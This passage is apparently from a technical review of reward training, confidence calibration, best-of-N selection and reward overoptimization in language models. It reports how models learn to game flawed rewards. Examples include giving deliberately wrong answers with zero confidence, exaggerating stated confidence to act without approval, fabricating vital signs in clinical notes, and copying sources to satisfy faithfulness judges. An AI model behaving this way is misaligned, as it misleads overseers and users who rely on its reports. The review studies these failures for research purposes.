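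| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, all 1,000 questions | ECE after correction, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6 | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9 | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree with errors | 54.9 | 0.103 | 0.042 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The increase in error from 0.097 to 0.103 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), as Sahoo acknowledges. After correction, the sycophantic model was better calibrated than the original. Its error was still slightly higher than the second model's (0.042 against 0.037). Sahoo attributes this gap to damage that the correction couldn't undo, but a difference that small is weak evidence of such damage.

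The experiment may have been too mild to show an effect. Before training, the model already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled cases, and the training was short. The test also seems to have used ordinary questions with no planted answers, so it could have missed a model that learned to flatter users who state an opinion but stayed well calibrated otherwise. In addition, the test measured letter probabilities, whereas the training rewarded confident words.

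### A reward for honest confidence

Reward training can make a model overconfident even without a biased reward model. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model loses no reward by guessing wildly or by claiming to be certain of its guess. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO with correctness rewards made Qwen3-8B more confident, and its calibration error on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO left models overconfident. It suggests that nearly all the answers the models produce are near-certain, so training has few cautious ones to reinforce.

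Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence q, then subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness reward y:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. An honest report earns p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

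Not every proper scoring rule has the second property. With a logarithmic term, the reward is 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, and it earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.3, this is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one than by making an honest attempt. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem, as the expected rewards for honest reports show.

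| Chance of being correct | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and double Brier | Correctness and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

An attempt beats deliberate failure only when p is above 0.5 with the double Brier penalty, and above about 0.65 with the logarithm.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general condition under which the best expected reward never falls as the probability p of a correct answer rises. Suppose an answer given with confidence q earns f(q) if correct and g(q) if wrong. When honest reporting is optimal, that reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest at p = 0, so it is enough that a correct answer given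 with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. The single Brier penalty meets this condition because both earn 0. The double penalty fails it because the correct answer earns −1, and the logarithmic penalty fails it because the correct answer's reward falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

### Do models exploit the flaw?

Damani and colleagues got mixed results with the logarithmic reward. In a toy task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, this reward drove accuracy to zero, because the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier reward, the model was right 34.4 per cent of the time. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy only slightly.

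Tan and colleagues used a smaller model (3 billion parameters) and did see the problem on realistic data. The table shows percentage accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, and on the easier problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
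| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The double Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, because giving up increases the expected reward only when success is unlikely. On two other datasets, the flawed rewards lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size also prevented the collapse.

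### Accuracy and calibration in practice

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with correctness-only training and with a *separate classifier*, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct. The mathematics results come from separate training runs.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | Six other tests, accuracy (%) | ECE | Mathematics accuracy (%) | ECE |
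|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 56.1 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 72.9 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 72.9 | 0.10 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 72.7 | 0.10 |

After correctness-only training, the model's confidence was near 100 per cent whatever it answered. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was therefore 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUC was 0.50, meaning that its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On unfamiliar tests, the ECE with this term was still large, at 0.21.

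The separate classifier is a strong alternative to the new reward. In mathematics, it matched the new reward's ECE and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. It doesn't change the policy, so it can't reduce accuracy, but it requires running a second large model.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later repeated the comparison on mathematics and found a larger drop in accuracy. The Brier reward lowered accuracy from 56.9 to 54.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5 to 52.1 per cent for a Llama model. The proof still holds because it describes the best possible policy, not what a limited training run will reach. A smaller reward gap probably contributed to the drop. For a model that reports its true confidence, q, a correct answer earns only 2q more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under correctness-only training. At a confidence of 0.1 the gap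 is 0.2, so training rewards improvement on hard problems less.

Lee and Lee ask the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. They penalise the squared difference between the two numbers when the answer is correct, and the square of the second number when it is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5 and 56.7 per cent, and reduced ECE further, from 0.22 to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.25 for the Llama model.

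But under their reward, a model no longer does best by stating the true probability. If both penalties had a weight of 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct would be 0.4. Lowering stated confidence can reduce ECE in a model that is still overconfident, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

### Confidence from agreement between answers

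Stated confidence can change with the wording of an answer even when the meaning stays the same. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, avoid it by measuring how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. They sample eight answers, group those with the same meaning and compute

confidence = e^(−H), where H = −Σ P(group) ln P(group)

If all eight agree, the confidence is 1. If six agree and the other two each say something different, it is 0.48.

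This works only if wrong answers vary. Correctness rewards don't ensure that, because a model that repeats one mistake eight times gets the same zero reward as a model that makes eight different mistakes. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second reward. For a correct answer, it equals the share of the other seven answers that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, the share that disagree. The correctness reward is still necessary, since eight different wrong answers would each get the maximum second reward.

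The table gives the average ECE on four question-answering datasets, and the accuracy on HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions.

| Model | ECE, correctness only | ECE, correctness and Brier | ECE, agreement reward | Accuracy, correctness only (%) | Accuracy, agreement reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 30.8 | 27.0 |
| Qwen | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
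| Mistral | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 30.7 | 29.8 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but accuracy on HotpotQA fell by between 0.8 and 3.8 points. The Brier column uses stated confidence and the other two columns use agreement, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the measure. Computing agreement also requires several answers per question, whereas stated confidence requires only one.

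### When confidence earns permission to act

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy only if the report affects no other reward. Suppose the restaurant agent may book without asking whenever its stated confidence is at least 0.8, and it earns a reward for completing bookings. Its true chance of success is 0.7. Reporting 0.8 worsens its expected Brier score by (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 but lets it book without asking. If both rewards have equal weight, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever booking without asking raises its expected booking reward by more than 0.01.

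*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. When some tasks exceed an agent's reliable competence, no policy can fully combine choosing the most useful action, reporting calibrated confidence and acting without approval. A larger calibration penalty reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate on tasks just below the threshold. Small exaggerations are also hard to catch, because halving an exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of outcomes an overseer needs to detect it.

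## Picking the highest-scoring action: selection error and reward hacking

Picking the highest-scoring answer can select one whose score exceeds its true quality, even when nothing in training rewards exaggeration. An answer can score highest because it is good or because an error happened to raise its score. Best-of-N is the simplest case because the policy and the evaluator stay fixed and only the number of candidates changes.

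### The optimizer's curse

Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good, with a true value of 0, and each score is the true value plus a random error from a standard normal distribution. The score of any single answer is right on average, but the highest of 10 scores averages 1.54 and the highest of 100 averages 2.51, even though the chosen answer is still worth 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

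Selection can still help when the answers differ in quality. In the next table, the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overrated by | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

With more candidates, the winner is better but also more overrated. Half of the variation in scores comes from quality and half from error, so an answer's expected value is half its score. Halving every score therefore removes the overrating, but the same answer still wins, so the regret remains 0.45 with 10 candidates and about 0.7 with 100.

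This regret arises with evaluators trained on ratings and with those trained on comparisons, since either kind can score a worse answer above a better one. Overrating is a separate problem, which harms someone who reads the winner's score as a forecast. Scores from an evaluator trained on comparisons don't justify that reading.

### When the winner is not overrated

Halving worked because it turned each score into the expected value of the answer given that score. Smith and Winkler's remedy relies on the same idea. Let vᵢ be the true value of candidate i, qᵢ its score and J the candidate that wins. If every qᵢ equals the expected value of vᵢ given all the scores, then

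E[v_J] = E[Σ 1(J = i) × E(vᵢ | all scores)] = E[Σ 1(J = i) × qᵢ] = E[q_J]

On average, the winner's true value equals its score. The choice depends only on the scores, so once they are known, learning which candidate won adds no information about its value. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same step in a proof discussed below.

Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition, because it involves only one score at a time. The two conditions are the same if the candidates are independent, since the other scores then carry no information about candidate i. But answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, so they are rarely independent.

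In an extreme example, half the prompts are easy and every answer to them is correct, while the other half are hard and every answer is wrong. Ninety per cent of the answers to easy prompts and 10 per cent of the answers to hard ones get a score of 0.9 from the evaluator, and the rest get 0.1. Across all prompts, 90 per cent of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, as are 10 per cent of those scored 0.1, so the expected calibration error is zero.

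With ten answers per prompt, almost every easy prompt has an answer scored 0.9, but so do 65 per cent of the hard prompts. If we pick the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, only 61 per cent of the picks scored 0.9 are correct. With 100 answers per prompt, this falls to 50 per cent.

A developer could have detected the problem from the other nine scores, because a prompt with one score of 0.9 and nine of 0.1 is almost certainly hard. To get a trustworthy probability for the winner, the developer can use all the scores, or fit the calibration on winners chosen from the same number of candidates as in use.

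### Errors in the rarest scores

Average calibration error can also be low because the errors are confined to scores that seldom occur. Suppose candidates are independent and an evaluator is perfectly calibrated except on the 1 per cent of candidates it scores highest. It gives those candidates a 0.95 probability of success, but only 35 per cent of them succeed. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, which looks excellent.

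| Candidates | Chance that the winner comes from the top 1 per cent | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 512 | 99% | 0.60 |

A calibration set of 1,000 answers would contain only about ten from the top 1 per cent, too few to measure this error well.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this observation into a test of whether a larger N will hurt. Let u be an answer's position among the scores for its prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that position. The average quality of the winner is then

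V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor N u^(N−1) gives the weight of each position u, and the weight concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so Platt scaling can't change the result. If Q never falls as u rises, a larger N never lowers average quality. A score that is calibrated for every prompt meets this condition, because a higher score then means a higher expected quality. A badly scaled score also meets it if it gets the order right on average, including among the highest scores.

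Whether Q falls near the top depends on the evaluator's errors. Gui and colleagues first assume that true quality has an upper limit and that each score is quality plus an independent error:

- With normal errors, huge errors are so rare that high quality remains the best explanation of a very high score. Selection keeps improving as N grows.
- With Laplace errors, which are large more often, selection improves up to a plateau.
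- With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is mostly a sign of an extreme error. As N grows, the winner's quality eventually returns to that of a random answer.

They then let the size of the error depend on quality. If scores are most erratic for bad answers, bad answers get the most extreme scores, and even normal errors can make the highest-scoring answer worse than a random one. In one simulation where this happened, the evaluator still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so an evaluator can rank answers well on average and still give its highest scores to bad ones.

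### Real reward models at 32 candidates and beyond

To see how often this happens, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on the five PPE collections described earlier, with 32 answers to each prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and collection, they compared the correctness of the four top-scoring answers with the average for all 32. The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, the programming collection.

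In those cases, selecting from more candidates could lower correctness considerably. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two candidates, and its correctness had fallen by 5.9 percentage points with 32. Taking one answer at random was better than any selection for Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and even the much larger Nemotron-340B, where the losses ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

The researchers then used half the labelled data to decide whether to reduce N, and tested the decision on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, this raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, but by only 0.85 points on average across all 65. A softer rule, which sometimes picks an answer other than the highest-scoring one, did about as well. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted where a smaller N would help almost as well as the new measure did (AUC 0.972 against 0.983). The new measure's main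 advantage is that it shows which values of N are risky.

It can only test values of N up to the number of labelled answers per prompt. In a second test, with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models clearly declined in performance when given both the question and the answer. One of them, Tulu, did decline when given only the answer. It did best with 4 candidates and scored 6.0 points lower with 256. The missing question can't fully explain this, because there was no clear decline when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format.

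### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did find a decline on mathematics, with a different reward model (OASST), a smaller policy (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters) and up to 512 candidates. Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the score of an answer when there is reason to doubt the evaluator. They assume that the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those the policy usually writes, and measure unfamiliarity as follows:

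1. Take the reward model's internal state T(s, a) at one layer, and keep the reward model fixed.
2. Train a small network P to predict that state on ordinary answers from the policy. This needs prompts but no labels of correctness.
3. For a new answer, compute the prediction error α = ‖P(s, a) − T(s, a)‖², which should be large when the answer is unusual.
4. Select the answer with the highest value of r(s, a) − λα, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

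The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K, so the other two tests also measure transfer. In the table, "best N" is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
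| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward, beat the reward model on every test and beat the combination of reward and penalty on both unfamiliar tests. On those two tests, this reward model did more harm than good at large N, so the results are stronger evidence for avoiding odd answers than for combining a penalty with a reward.

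The strength of the penalty also matters. In a separate GSM8K test at N = 512, accuracy was 71.2 per cent with no penalty, 72.5 with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0 with a weight of 0.8. When the small network learned to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's internal state, the best result was 74.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues also prove that pessimism beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions they call somewhat strong.

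Unlike Platt scaling, the penalty can change which answer scores highest. It is designed to lower scores, so it doesn't produce a calibrated probability. It could also rule out a correct answer that uses an unusual method.

### How true quality can rise and then fall

Even if a score correlates with quality, optimizing strongly for the score can lower quality. Suppose a policy gives three answers to a medical question equally often. Answer X is useless, Y is correct and plainly written, and Z is polished but gets an important detail wrong.

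| Answer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 10 | 8 |
| Z | 3 | 9 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.66, and the evaluator orders two of the three pairs correctly. Yet Z scores highest, and its quality of 3 is below the average of 4.33, so picking the top-scoring answer is worse in expectation than choosing at random.

Reinforcement learning can apply the same pressure gradually. When training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

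(original probability) × e^(β × score)

where β grows as the drift penalty weakens. The three answers then produce this curve:

| β | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67 | 4.33 |
| 0.3 | 8.26 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 8.73 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 8.88 | 3.83 |
| No drift penalty | 9.00 | 3.00 |

At first, training mainly removes X, which improves quality. Later it mainly replaces Y with Z. The score rises throughout, so the change can't be detected from the score alone.

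Rating-trained and ranking-trained evaluators can both make this mistake. An evaluator calibrated at every score would not, because it would give Z a 3. Platt scaling would still leave Z with the highest score.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as this kind of reweighting and proves that it can amplify errors in the reward. For evaluators that judge whether an answer is acceptable, Gans recommends training on a proper scoring rule first and applying preferences afterwards. If showing a bad answer becomes more or less harmful, the developer moves the acceptance threshold and keeps the same evaluator.

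The argument for this separation is that building costs into the training loss can blur distinctions a later user needs. This argument holds under stated conditions, and Gans notes that it can be better to build preferences in when people struggle to use probabilities. But separation doesn't remove the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator wrongly gives Z a probability of 0.9, Z still passes any threshold up to 0.9.

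### Overoptimization and the amount of data

The rise and fall in the three-answer example is known as *overoptimization*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human annotators, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimized against those. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, the gold reward first rose like √K and then declined. Here K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-N,

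K = log N − (N − 1) / N

which is 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.2 for 512.

The 2022 experiments also varied the amount of preference data but did not produce a clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from M comparisons. The gain in true reward over the original policy is at most

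σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of m normal values lies at most σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data therefore limit how good an answer anyone can identify, however hard they optimize. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further movement can't raise this limit.

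The formula bounds the gain but doesn't imply a decline. The reward model in the proof equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons, which is the condition under which the winner is not overrated. When a reward model meets this condition, stronger optimization never lowers the true reward on average, so a decline comes from a reward model that doesn't meet it.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each trained model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward at any N. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M itself explained 57.1 per cent, so its results don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms.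 For the larger models, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when noise reversed a third of the labels.

Extra comparisons therefore justify only a little more optimization. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The law has not yet been tested on human preferences or trained policies, since the experiments used a model's preferences and either selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy.

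### When training produces new answers

Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the original policy gives. Training can change the policy so that rare answers become common, and a calibration fitted on the original answers may then be inaccurate.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows the problem in clinical note writing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with a judge as the reward. They either left the judge unchanged or first recalibrated it on a small sample of notes, which came either from the original model or from *envelope sampling*. Envelope sampling draws notes from a different distribution, presumably one meant to cover what training might lead to. A reference score from 0 to 18 measured quality.

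| Model | Reference score | Notes with a substantive fabrication (%) | Notes with three or more fabricated vital signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 12.36 | 71.9 | 0.81 |
| Trained, judge not recalibrated | 10.25 | 90.3 | 22.12 |
| Trained, judge recalibrated on the original model's notes | 10.70 | 90.3 | 17.38 |
| Trained, judge recalibrated by envelope sampling | 12.62 | 65.3 | 0.19 |

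Recalibrating on the original model's notes barely helped, even though those were the notes the policy wrote at the start of training. Most of the difference came from which notes were used for recalibration. Each method had only one training run, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the difference in fabricated vital signs is very large.

The mathematics runs in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* showed that calibration doesn't always break down as the policy changes. This may be partly because an error causes harm only if it concerns behaviour the policy can reach. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this by training the same policy on several deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every attempt. Three of the four kinds of weakness caused problems, and the other did no harm. The study concludes that training exploits a verifier's tendency to overrate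 behaviour the policy can reach.

Training on one weakened verifier brought the reported reward to 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact verifier raised the true reward to 0.871, so the task was learnable. The policy's answers stayed a normal length, so a developer watching for padding would have missed the problem.

Comparing answers instead of scoring them, as in a tournament, offers no general protection against a judge's errors. If the judge overrates some feature, answers with that feature will win their matches.

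### Answers that copied their sources

Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator fails if it predicts the wrong outcome, as can happen in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A RAG system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Developers often assess the answers with a reference-free judge, which checks for qualities such as faithfulness to the documents without comparing the answers to a correct one.

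Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG models with GRPO and a related method, using easily computed word-based measures as proxies for the judges' criteria. The models learned to copy their source documents. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, average accuracy was 0.21 after training, compared with 0.51 for the original model, counting only answers that the model stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

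A faithfulness judge would rate text copied from the documents highly, because the documents support their own sentences. An evaluator could predict that judge's ratings with perfect calibration and still reward a response that never answers the question. Training the evaluator on comparisons wouldn't help if the comparisons used the same criterion. Fixing this requires another kind of label, such as whether the stated answer is correct.

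The judge's average score can also hide the problem because it leaves out answers that received no score. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic measure, returned no score for 28 to 41 per cent of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 per cent of the original model's answers to the same questions.

In a controlled comparison with six matched training runs, an attempted fix that penalized bad formatting raised the rate of verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned the outputs. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) likewise found that faithfulness rewards lead to copying in long answers and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

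*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar loss without retrieval. Accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072 while a reward for lawyerly surface features kept rising. The responses grew until they filled the permitted length, leaving no room for the answer line. Missing answer lines accounted for the whole fall, so the low score isn't evidence that the model lost legal knowledge.

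The harm from copying in Nagori's experiments also depended on what the copied text replaced. Models that only repeated the question in a marked section kept their accuracy. When a model stated its answer before it began to copy, the copied text was unnecessary but left the answer intact.
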